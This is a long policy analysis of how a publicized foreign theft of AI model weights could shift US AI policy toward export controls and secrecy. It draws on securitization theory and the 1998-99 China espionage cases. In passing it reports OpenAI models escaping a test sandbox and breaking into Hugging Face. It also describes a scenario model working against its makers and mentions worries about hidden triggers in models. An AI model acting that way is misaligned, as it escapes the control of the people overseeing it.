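# How a publicized foreign theft of AI model weights could turn domestic AI policy toward national security

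## Stolen model weights and the policies a theft might change

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns during training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of computing power to produce them. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Former American security officials have warned for years that foreign intelligence services, especially China's, want these files.

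A publicized theft of model weights could change government policy as well as the companies' security. The AI laws that American states have passed mostly concern harm that models might cause. News that a foreign government had stolen a leading model would raise the different problem of who has the models and how to keep them from rivals. Policy might then move toward export controls, secrecy and government support for the industry. Safety rules might lose support or survive alongside the new measures.

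### What a thief would gain

*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a House committee on competition with China, argued that someone who steals the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) gets its full abilities without paying to train it, and can run or adapt it immediately. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted Anthropic's security chief as saying that protecting "that one file" takes up almost half of the job.

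Running a stolen model still takes many specialized chips, which limits what a thief can do with it. A country such as Russia lacks the hardware and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, according to Banerjee in *Why Steal Model Weights?*. Selling public access to a stolen model would therefore usually earn little, and its value lies in private use. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China had only limited reasons to steal American AI until recently. Lohn gave several reasons for the change. Leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in cyberattacks. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, off the open market, so a foreign government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it. The AI companies also held lists of thousands of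 newly found flaws, which are themselves worth stealing.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gave another reason why unreleased models may be more valuable to steal. It argued that models built to automate AI research could help Chinese developers produce the next generation themselves. They could also use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, and so get around American limits on chip sales. Lohn was more guarded about motive, calling the incentives "mixed". In his account, Chinese companies compete more on cheap, widely available models than on peak ability, and the Chinese government blocks American AI services and worries about hidden triggers in foreign models.

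Politicians and companies often also use the word "theft" for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another without access to its weights. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a "student" model that learns from a "teacher" and picks up its abilities but not its safeguards. A distiller must be able to query the American company's model, through its own accounts or other people's, and gets only an imitation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

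The other is the theft of trade secrets, such as training methods and the design of data centers. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology. As Mahmood pointed out, such secrets often need much further work before they are useful, whereas weights are ready to run. Trade secrets are also hard to protect, since many engineers must know them to do their jobs.

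The law also treats these acts differently. Lohn found it uncertain whether distillation violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright law or the economic espionage statute. The law is clearer on a foreign state's break-in. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said officials would probably follow the usual sequence of treating it as a computer crime, giving the hacking group a name, and eventually bringing an indictment or sanctions. None of those steps requires new AI policy. Using "theft" for both acts can lead readers to misjudge the evidence, because a bill that senators introduced in April 2026 as the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation. Support in Congress for such a bill is at best a rough guide to how Congress would treat stolen weights.

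### No confirmed case, and why publicity matters

As of December 5, 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen the weights of a leading American model. The closest claim to the contrary is Mahmood's testimony that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. Mahmood took this from a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI and named none of the insiders, so it is hearsay, though it may be true. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 about weak counterintelligence and the targeting of AI labs, but it included no account of a completed theft of weights.

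The public evidence shows an opportunity for theft. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic against a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported that both companies stood at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers working for a state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessment without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic's own risk report in August said that its safeguards could not handle state attackers using novel methods, and that no other frontier developer's could either. Mahmood noted that intruders might copy weights and go undetected for a long time. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak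 evidence that no theft has occurred.

A theft's effect on policy, though, depends heavily on whether it becomes public. An agency that discovers a theft in secret can warn the company, open an investigation or change how it handles its own models. The few members of Congress who receive classified briefings may push for further action. But voters and most of the legislators who write statutes and budgets cannot react to a theft they have not heard about.

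The law does not ensure that the public would hear of a theft. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said the reports go to the state's emergency services office and cover only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. On that description, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft unless it led to such harm. KQED found no rule in force that would require AI developers to disclose such incidents to the public. The public would therefore learn of a theft only if the company or the government chose to disclose it, or if someone leaked it.

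The first reports might also not identify the culprit. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, disclosed a break-in, and days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out during a test. A weight theft would become the kind of shock discussed here only once the public believed that the weights had been stolen and that a foreign state had them.

### Four kinds of policy

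Safety regulation means rules to prevent harm from a model's behavior or its misuse, such as requirements for testing, incident reports and audits. California, for example, requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it.

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the best-known AI example, the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had nonetheless smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of these chips.

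Export controls can also apply within the United States. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, known as a "deemed export." If the Commerce Department controlled the weights of a certain class of model, a laboratory in San Francisco might need a license before one of its own Chinese engineers could open the file. That would affect a large part of the workforce, since about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, according to figures Mahmood cited. Mahmood saw these researchers as a route for espionage. Lohn wanted to offer them more visas and a warmer welcome, arguing that attracting them drains talent from China.

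An executive order of June 2026 brought classification, which restricts information to people with a government clearance, into the testing of AI models. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the order provides for a "classified benchmarking process" that would measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine which models the order covers.

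Industrial policy is the use of money, procurement, land or trade rules to build up chosen domestic industries. A federal guarantee for loans to build data centers would be an example. Lohn listed others that Congress might face, such as redirecting energy and water supplies to AI and relaxing construction rules. He wanted Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before receiving such help.

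Some measures fall into more than one of these categories. Lohn also proposed mandatory cybersecurity standards for large AI developers, modeled on the Transportation Security Administration's directives for pipelines and railways. Such a rule looks like safety regulation but serves to stop spies. It makes sense to classify it by its main purpose and by who enforces it.

### The law in December 2026

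Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. These laws may not add much protection for model weights. Lohn described the cybersecurity requirements in the California and New York laws as abstract.

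No federal statute sets binding safety duties for frontier AI. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier bills before Congress as of December 4, none of which would override stronger state laws.

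The White House has moved faster. Its June order was voluntary and expressly excluded mandatory approval of models, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* noted. In mid-September President Trump announced a new agency called AI Force, which *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) presented as a response to industry leaders' statements that AI development needed to slow. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. Much of federal safety oversight thus rests on executive decisions, which a president could redirect after a theft without a vote in Congress.

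### What would count as a shift

Speeches about China would prove little, since there are plenty of them already. Five things would show whether policy itself had moved.

| Indicator | Position in early December 2026 | Change that would point toward national security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | State safety laws and federal executive action | Officials rely on export-control, emergency or secrecy powers |
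| Deciding agency | Security agencies and the Treasury lead the classified tests; the pending bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department | BIS, the NSA or the Pentagon takes over decisions about releasing or sharing models |
| Secrecy | Cyber benchmarking is classified; California's incident reports go to the state | Safety results or research become classified, or laboratory staff need clearances |
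| Money | Lohn describes BIS as underfunded and CISA as understaffed | New funds go to enforcement, counterintelligence or favored companies ahead of safety testing |
| Pending safety bills | Three federal frontier bills, none of them law | The bills stall, lose their safety provisions or gain clauses that cancel state laws |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. A headline that Commerce will take charge would therefore leave the second row unresolved until it was clear which office had the power.

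AI policy had already shifted somewhat toward national security before any theft. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the June order gave the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and did not mention CAISI, which had recently had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements. Only further change could be a response to stolen weights. A White House framework for protecting AI research from foreign spies would be an easy change to recognize. According to Defense One, the White House had issued directives to protect quantum research from such spying but had set up no equivalent framework for AI.

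The congressional calendar will make the last row harder to interpret. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take control. If a safety bill lapses in January, that is not evidence that a spy scandal killed it. A better test is whether its sponsors reintroduce it and what the new version contains.

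Changes in the first four indicators would not show whether security measures had replaced safety rules or been added to them. If Congress required export licenses for weights but kept every audit and incident-reporting requirement, it would be layering security measures on top of safety rules. Displacement would mean that the safety rules no longer existed or were no longer enforced.

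## Securitization theory and its predictions for a weight theft

How officials described a theft, and who believed them, would partly determine whether security measures replaced safety rules or were added to them. Securitization theory, from international relations, deals with that process. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version, known as the Copenhagen School approach, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

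### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object," the thing to be protected. This is most often the nation or the state, but it can also be an economy or a culture. The actor argues that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with an existential threat, so the government needs extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or permission to skip normal procedures. This claim is called a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

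In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) described and revised the 1998 book's scale of public issues. At the low end are nonpoliticized issues, which the state leaves alone. Politicized issues involve public debate, government decisions and public money. Once an issue is securitized, officials handle it faster than debate allows and may break legal or social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the low end was almost empty, since governments regulate nearly everything, so they redefined it to cover issues that specialists settle by consensus, away from the news. Protecting model weights was long an issue of this kind, handled by company engineers. The warnings to Congress in 2026 politicized it.

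The theory is based on the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver compared calling something a security problem to betting, making a promise or naming a ship. An official who uses the word "security" claims a special right for the state to block the danger by whatever means it needs. Wæver's model was war. A state that loses a war may no longer be able to decide anything else for itself, so a security problem is supposed to come before all other issues.

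Securitization theory explains why people accept a claim about a threat, but it can't be used to determine whether the threat is real. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) gives the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had no such stockpile. People can also fail to recognize a real threat. If a foreign intelligence service stole a dangerous model, Congress could still treat the theft as a private matter for the company and its insurers.

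Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed conditions that help a securitizing move succeed. The claim should follow the usual plot of a security argument, with an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should hold a position of authority. It also helps if the alleged threat resembles something people already fear, such as tanks near a border.

Desecuritization is the return of an issue to ordinary political bargaining. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this outcome in the long run. Wæver doubted that treating more problems as security problems was an improvement, because the label gives the state a leading role and lets those in power take control of an issue. Hansen and Nissenbaum warned that an emergency can end without the issue returning to public debate. If Congress let emergency rules on model weights expire but left a technical panel at the National Security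 Agency to decide who could see the weights, the public would still have no say.

### Who has to accept the claim

The audience is the least developed part of the theory, and Wertman and Kaunert (2022) put it first among the elements that need more work. Wæver wrote in 1995 that a security problem is, by definition, whatever elites declare to be one, which gives the audience no role. The 1998 book required the audience's acceptance but gave only vague signs by which to recognize it. On the earlier view, a president could make a weight theft a security problem simply by declaring it one, while on the later view Congress, the courts or the AI companies could refuse to accept the declaration.

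Thierry Balzacq gave the audience a larger role in a 2005 article. According to van der Westhuizen's *Huawei or the US way?* (2024), Balzacq argued that success depends on the speaker, the audience and the context together. The speaker has to connect with what the audience feels, needs and wants, at a time that seems critical enough. Van der Westhuizen gave more weight than Balzacq did to opponents who offer a different account of the facts, and used their role to help explain why Brazil and South Africa did not adopt American warnings about Huawei, the Chinese telecom company.

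There may also be several audiences. Balzacq and colleagues discuss Salter's research, which separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. They also describe Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was the approval the government needed. Balzacq and colleagues call a group that can grant such approval the "enabling audience."

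After a weight theft, the enabling audience would depend on the measure. A president can sign an executive order without a vote, but new spending or a new criminal offense needs Congress's approval. A rule requiring laboratories to vet their staff needs companies to comply, or judges to uphold it if companies sue. A poll showing public alarm would therefore be weak evidence of whether any of these measures would go through.

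### Security as routine work

Didier Bigo and others, sometimes called the Paris School, put less emphasis on speeches. In their account, police officers, border guards and intelligence officers produce security through daily work with databases, forms and procedures. These professionals also link problems that used to be separate. Balzacq and colleagues gave the example of migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, which officials came to handle together as security matters, while other ways of understanding them, such as seeing them as results of social inequality, became less influential.

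Weight theft could join a list of that kind. American officials already deal with chip smuggling, distillation, trade-secret theft and worries about Chinese researchers. An agency that kept all of these in one case file would tend to see an engineer's visa application and a break-in at a data center as parts of the same problem, even if no one declared an emergency. If Bigo is right, the June 2026 order that assigned classified model tests to security agencies may matter more than a president's speech on the day of a theft, because the staff, clearances and procedures would already be in place.

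This makes it harder to identify securitization by looking for exceptional measures. Basaran, whose research Balzacq and colleagues also reviewed, found that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional arrangements, such as waiting zones inside airports. A licensing rule for model weights could look just as ordinary and still determine who may work in an American laboratory.

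### Lessons from cyber security

In 1998 the Copenhagen School argued that cyber security needed no separate theory because hacking had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed in 2009, citing a presidential commission on critical infrastructure, a national cyber strategy and a NATO-backed cyber defense center.

They argued that damage to a computer network becomes a security issue only when someone ties it to something larger, such as the state, society or the economy. The same is true of stolen model weights. When a foreign intelligence service copies them from a company's servers, the company loses control of its property, but someone still has to explain why the country has lost something as well.

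Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three ways of making such a link. "Hypersecuritization" strings dangers together into one rapid catastrophe. A speaker might say that the thieves will use the model to find software flaws, and that attacks through those flaws will shut down banks and power grids. "Everyday security practices" connect the danger to things people have experienced, such as credit card fraud. That connection would be weak after a weight theft, because copying a chatbot doesn't change how it works for its users. "Technification" presents the issue as one for neutral experts. This would be easy, since only company engineers and intelligence analysts could examine most of the evidence.

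Their main case was Estonia. In April and May 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and took down those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The defense minister called it a national security situation, and newspapers abroad wrote of the first war in cyberspace. Estonian officials said they had traced the first round to addresses in the Russian presidential administration, which Russia denied. The second round came through hijacked computers in about 50 countries.

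Estonia could not persuade its NATO allies to treat the episode as an attack on its sovereignty, which might have triggered the alliance's mutual defense commitment. According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, this was because there was no accepted evidence of an official Russian source and because the attackers did not damage critical infrastructure. One British newspaper remarked that no one had died. NATO still sent experts, and over the following year it adopted a cyber defense policy, created an authority to manage it and supported the new center in Tallinn.

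A weight theft would probably share both weaknesses of the Estonian case, since attribution might rest on secret evidence and there would be no physical damage to film. However, Estonia was asking other governments for help, while Washington would not need an ally's consent to act at home. The Estonian case is better evidence about the kind of response to expect, because new security institutions appeared even though the dramatic claim fell short.

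### The nation or humanity, a threat or a risk

*Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to claims on a larger scale than the single state. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity are one example. *Huawei, 5G and Security* (Friis and Lysne, 2021) reports that Buzan and Wæver considered such claims more likely to break down than national ones, since individual states can reject them or pull out. It suggests that the ties between speaker and audience are usually weaker at that larger scale.

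Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, concluded that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change had yet succeeded. The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to act against dangers to human survival. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified the main factor as whether the great powers agree or compete. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) called long-run reliance on nuclear weapons a recipe for catastrophe and examined how states adopted the bomb and then could not give it up.

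A publicized theft by China would make great-power rivalry the main subject of the news. If Sears was right, that rivalry would weaken the case for treating AI as a common danger and strengthen the case for treating it as a national asset. Some people would draw the opposite lesson, that no government can keep dangerous models under control, so both sides should stop building them. They would have to argue this to an audience that had just learned of a hostile act.

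Speakers can also choose between threat logic and risk logic when they talk about danger. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares the two, adapting a comparison from Rhinard and colleagues. Threat logic describes direct harm to something valuable and calls for defense against an outside danger. It can justify secrecy and action without the usual limits. Risk logic describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, safety margins and better management. Ordinary politics uses neither logic and weighs an issue against other goods, such as growth or privacy.

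Either logic could fit the same theft. One senator could say that China robbed the United States and must not do so again, which would favor export controls and counterintelligence. Another could say that a company left a dangerous file badly protected and that the next thief might be a criminal gang. That argument would favor audits and security standards, which safety advocates could support.

### Focusing events and ready-made proposals

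Political scientists who study policymaking explain the effect of shocks differently. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years, then attach it to whatever problem has everyone's attention when a crisis or an election opens a "policy window." In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events," sudden and harmful events that can open such windows. He found that their effect depends heavily on whether organized groups are ready to use them.

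Congress, for example, had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

On this account, a theft would help whoever already had a proposal drafted. In December 2026 that includes the sponsors of the anti-distillation bill, people who want more money for BIS, and Lohn, who proposes mandatory cybersecurity standards. It also includes the sponsors of the three frontier AI bills, who could present government access to laboratories as protection against spies. Safety advocates would have a better chance than securitization theory suggests.

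Under Birkland's definition, policymakers and the public learn of a typical focusing event almost simultaneously, as they do with an earthquake. A weight theft might not fit this definition, because a company and the FBI could know about it for months before anyone else. They could use that time to agree on a response, and opponents would then hear about the problem and the proposed solution on the same day.

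Securitization theory and Kingdon's model are partly compatible. Léonard and Kaunert, as Balzacq and colleagues noted, proposed using Kingdon's model within securitization theory to show how different audiences affect one another. But the two differ over where a policy's content comes from. A law passed after a theft would support Kingdon's model if it mostly repeated the text of older bills, and securitization theory if it created powers that no one had proposed before and justified them by the thief's identity.

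### An invented announcement

Suppose that in March 2027 the attorney general and the FBI director announce at a press conference that a Chinese intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased American model four months earlier. The evidence is classified. That evening the president says the theft endangers the country's survival as a free and leading power, and promises action within days. Nothing like this has happened, but the example shows how the parts of the theory fit together.

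The president is the main securitizing actor, with the two officials in support. The developer might join them, since describing the thief as unstoppable would draw attention away from its own security. The referent object in the president's speech is the nation. A lawyer for the developer might instead speak of stolen property, and a safety researcher might speak of a danger to everyone. Both could accept all the facts in the FBI's account.

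To present the theft as an existential threat, the president needs to explain what could follow, such as China using the model to automate its own research and permanently overtake the United States. The argument is stronger because no one can take back a copied file. The obvious objection is that China would need chips to carry this out. Friis and Lysne argued that a securitizing move would fail if a simple technical solution removed every concern behind it. Better security would answer only part of the president's case, because it could protect the next model but would do nothing about the stolen one.

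Context would help the accusation in some ways, because many members of Congress already distrust China and the accusation resembles earlier ones. But after the Hugging Face break-in, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's own models, reporters would ask how the FBI knew who was responsible this time. The government would face Estonia's problem if it kept its evidence secret, but publishing the evidence might reveal how American intelligence watches Chinese hackers.

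The audience's reaction would then depend on what the president asked for. An indictment and sanctions are ordinary tools, so the president would need to do little persuading. An immediate ban on foreign nationals handling frontier weights would be harder to get accepted. Laboratories would lose staff, and some might go to court. Congress might hold hearings on the ban or quietly fund its enforcement. If the companies complied, the judges upheld the ban and Congress funded it, the securitizing move would have succeeded, even if most voters had paid no attention.

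Meanwhile the work that interests Bigo would go on out of sight, as agencies added the case to their files and changed their vetting forms. Desecuritization might come a year later, when the developer had released better models and the stolen one looked old. Officials might let the ban lapse, or replace it with an ordinary license that companies could apply for and politicians could argue about, but agencies would probably keep the changed vetting forms.

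### Three predictions

The theories lead to three different expectations about policy after a theft.

Displacement is most likely if threat logic prevails and the referent object is America's lead over China. Anything that slows American developers, including safety rules, then seems to help the thief. Officials could argue that the country cannot risk the delay of state audits during an emergency, and that foreign spies can learn where to look from published safety reports. For displacement to happen, the enabling audience would have to accept that safety and speed conflict, not just that China is dangerous.

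Layering is more likely if risk logic survives alongside threat logic, or if several groups use the same window to pass their own proposals. It is also more likely if, as Guo and Zhang (2026) argued in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, governments turn alarm about AI into policy through the institutions and habits they already have. In their account, the United States mostly does this by assessing and managing risks sector by sector. They relied on official documents written without a confirmed weight theft in view, so their argument describes how institutions normally shape policy and cannot show that this influence would withstand a shock.

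No lasting change would follow if the audience rejected the claim, or accepted it briefly and then lost interest. Disputed attribution, a lack of visible harm and well-organized opponents would make either outcome more likely.

| What to watch | Displacement | Layering | No lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laws | Congress cancels state laws, or officials stop enforcing them | Developers still face audits and reporting duties | The laws develop much as they would have without a theft |
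| Security powers | Secrecy or emergency rules take the place of public safety duties | Licenses, staff vetting or cybersecurity standards come on top of safety duties | Temporary orders lapse and no statute follows |
| Money and staff | Agencies move resources from safety testing to counterintelligence | Both kinds of work receive resources | Budgets return to their earlier course |
| Official arguments | Safety rules help China | Tested models and secure models are part of the same job | Few officials mention the theft |

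In the first month after an announcement, all three outcomes could look alike, with speeches, hearings and perhaps an emergency order. A fair comparison would require waiting at least until Congress had completed a budget and the first temporary measures had come up for renewal. The last column is the hardest to establish, since a bill that passed after a theft might have passed anyway.

A theft could also produce layering in statute and displacement in practice. Congress could keep every safety duty while the government classified the test results, which would leave the public with no way to check whether developers were meeting their obligations.

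### Could the theory be wrong?

Critics say that securitization theory is hard to falsify because it can fit any outcome. If policy changes after an alarming speech, an analyst can say that the audience accepted the claim, and if nothing changes, that the move failed. Research practice has made the problem worse. Stritzel (2007) complained of contradictory applications of the theory and quoted Wæver's admission that empirical studies do not follow a standard format. Balzacq and colleagues found that scholars had mostly studied successful cases, which makes securitizing moves look more powerful than they are.

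Defenders can reply that researchers can measure acceptance separately from the policy it is supposed to explain. Polls can show whether voters believe the claim. Votes in Congress, court rulings and company compliance show whether the groups with formal power went along. Researchers can also check whether a government used emergency authority, shortened public consultation or began classifying information it used to publish. Van der Westhuizen's study helps here because it recorded a failure and examined trade ties, existing equipment and opponents' arguments as possible reasons.

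This reply works only if researchers set their standards beforehand. The theory has no threshold for how many votes amount to acceptance or how unusual a measure must be. Balzacq and colleagues reported that Jackson suggested using a change in policy as the indicator, but policies change by degrees, and the suggestion brings back the circular reasoning. Basaran's point about ordinary laws is even harder to answer, because a test that counts only emergency powers would miss a large part of what security agencies do. For a weight theft, it makes sense to record who consented and what changed separately. If Congress, the courts and the companies all accepted that the nation's survival was at stake but policy did not change, the theory would have failed.

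### Two published forecasts

Two widely read works have predicted the theft of AI secrets or weights and described what the government would do. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories were so poorly defended that China could steal their main research secrets, and later the weights of models able to do AI research themselves. He expected the national security state to step in by 2027 or 2028 with some form of government project to build advanced AI. Researchers would move to secure sites, and the leading companies might work with the government much as defense contractors do. In the essay, the government takes over mainly because of growing alarm at what the models can do, and this does not require a publicized theft.

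In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The company detects the transfer and tells the White House. The government adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese developer that received the model. Security clearances for staff come a few months later. The government begins formal oversight of the company only in October, after someone leaks a memo to the press about a newer model that may be working against its makers.

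In *AI 2027*, the theft leads to tighter security and then the leak about a misbehaving model leads to oversight, an order close to layering. But in the story the company tells the White House about the theft. *AI 2027* therefore predicts how officials would react in private, and is little guide to how a public announcement would affect Congress or voters.

Both works are forecasts. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, so their views on laboratory security carry some weight, but that experience gave them no special knowledge of how Congress would behave. They also wrote partly to persuade. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed Aschenbrenner's essay as a speech act, so a forecast can itself be part of a securitizing move. An official who had read the essay might favor a government project after a theft because the idea was familiar.

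Exercises call for similar caution. *AI 2027* said that about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, had informed its scenario. Such games can reveal options that planners have overlooked, but their results depend on the players and on the situation the designers give them. Hansen and Nissenbaum described a 1996 RAND Corporation exercise that combined electronic bank robberies by Russians with plane crashes, train crashes and power failures at airbases. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* criticized disaster scenarios in cyber security as unrealistic and as a tactic for winning attention. A game that begins with a confirmed Chinese theft leaves out the kind of dispute over attribution that did much to weaken Estonia's case.

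## Case study: the Chinese espionage disclosures of 1998 and 1999

The closest historical match to a publicized weight theft is a pair of disclosures about China. In 1998 newspapers reported that two American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets. In 1999 they reported that China had obtained secret information about American nuclear warheads. Congress changed the law after each disclosure.

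Both disclosures concerned American technology lost to China, whereas later disputes over Huawei's telecom equipment and TikTok were about foreign products used in the United States. A government can ban a foreign product, and much of the danger ends when people stop using it, but it can't recall a warhead design that another country has obtained. It can only protect its other secrets, make the lost one harder to use, or punish those responsible. Since the foreign spies are usually out of reach, the new rules mostly affect the country's own companies and scientists.

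A theft of model weights would resemble the satellite case in that a private company held the technology, and the nuclear case in that a foreign state took it secretly. But engineers who steal information about a warhead still have to design, build and test a weapon, unlike someone who copies a model. The warhead designs were also classified and held in government-owned laboratories before the theft, so the nuclear case can't show whether the federal government would classify a private company's work.

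### Rocket failures and a new export law

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed into a village near the launch site. Insurers rejected China's explanation and demanded an outside review. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) recounts that a Loral executive chaired the review and that engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part. In May Loral employees faxed the preliminary findings to China without an export license. Hughes had also given Chinese engineers unlicensed advice after earlier launch failures.

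In the same year, the Clinton administration finished moving commercial satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Satellite makers had welcomed the move because the State Department, which licenses munitions, gives priority to national security, while Commerce also weighs exporters' interests.

On April 4, 1998, the *New York Times* reported that a grand jury was investigating Loral and Hughes. Loral's chairman was a major donor to the Democratic Party, and in February President Clinton had cleared the way for another Loral satellite to go to China over objections from the Justice Department's criminal division. On May 19 House Speaker Newt Gingrich announced a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate. The next day the House voted to prohibit satellite exports to China. Lamb took the vote as a sign that the committee's findings were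 a foregone conclusion.

The lasting change was a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999 that returned satellite licensing to the State Department. House and Senate negotiators agreed to the provision on September 17. Clinton strongly opposed it but signed the bill on October 17. The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers Under U.S. Satellite Export Policy*. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) complained in *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University, that Congress had added the provision without committee hearings or floor debate.

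Lamb attributed the result to three overlapping conflicts. State Department officials wanted their authority back, Republicans in Congress were fighting Clinton, and a group of about 40 Washington insiders who called themselves the "Blue Team" wanted to end closer ties with China. The House had released part of the Starr report, the basis for Clinton's impeachment, six days before the negotiators agreed on the provision. The case fits Kingdon's model well because opponents of satellite exports had a simple proposal ready, to restore an arrangement that had ended two years earlier. It also shows how a president can lose such a dispute without being persuaded, because the provision was one of dozens in a large defense bill and vetoing it would have meant rejecting the rest of the bill too.

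Congress voted before there was any news of nuclear espionage, so that news could not have caused the vote. The Cox Committee turned to nuclear secrets only after October 15, 1998, when Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, told it of a problem in that area. It first took testimony on the subject on November 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. By then the satellite provision was law. The transfer is evidence of how Congress reacted to companies sharing their knowledge during a campaign-finance scandal. At most, the later news may have influenced how strictly the State Department used its new powers.

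### The nuclear disclosures

Newspapers began reporting in January 1999 that China might have obtained secrets about the W88, a compact warhead carried by missiles on Trident submarines. A front-page article in the *New York Times* in early March turned the reports into a national scandal.

American intelligence had known about the problem since 1995, when an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W88. The Cox Committee later disclosed that Chinese intelligence had directed the informant. The Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets* (2006) explained that no one knew why China would reveal what it had. The possibilities included making its nuclear deterrent more credible, setting off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, and making a mistake.

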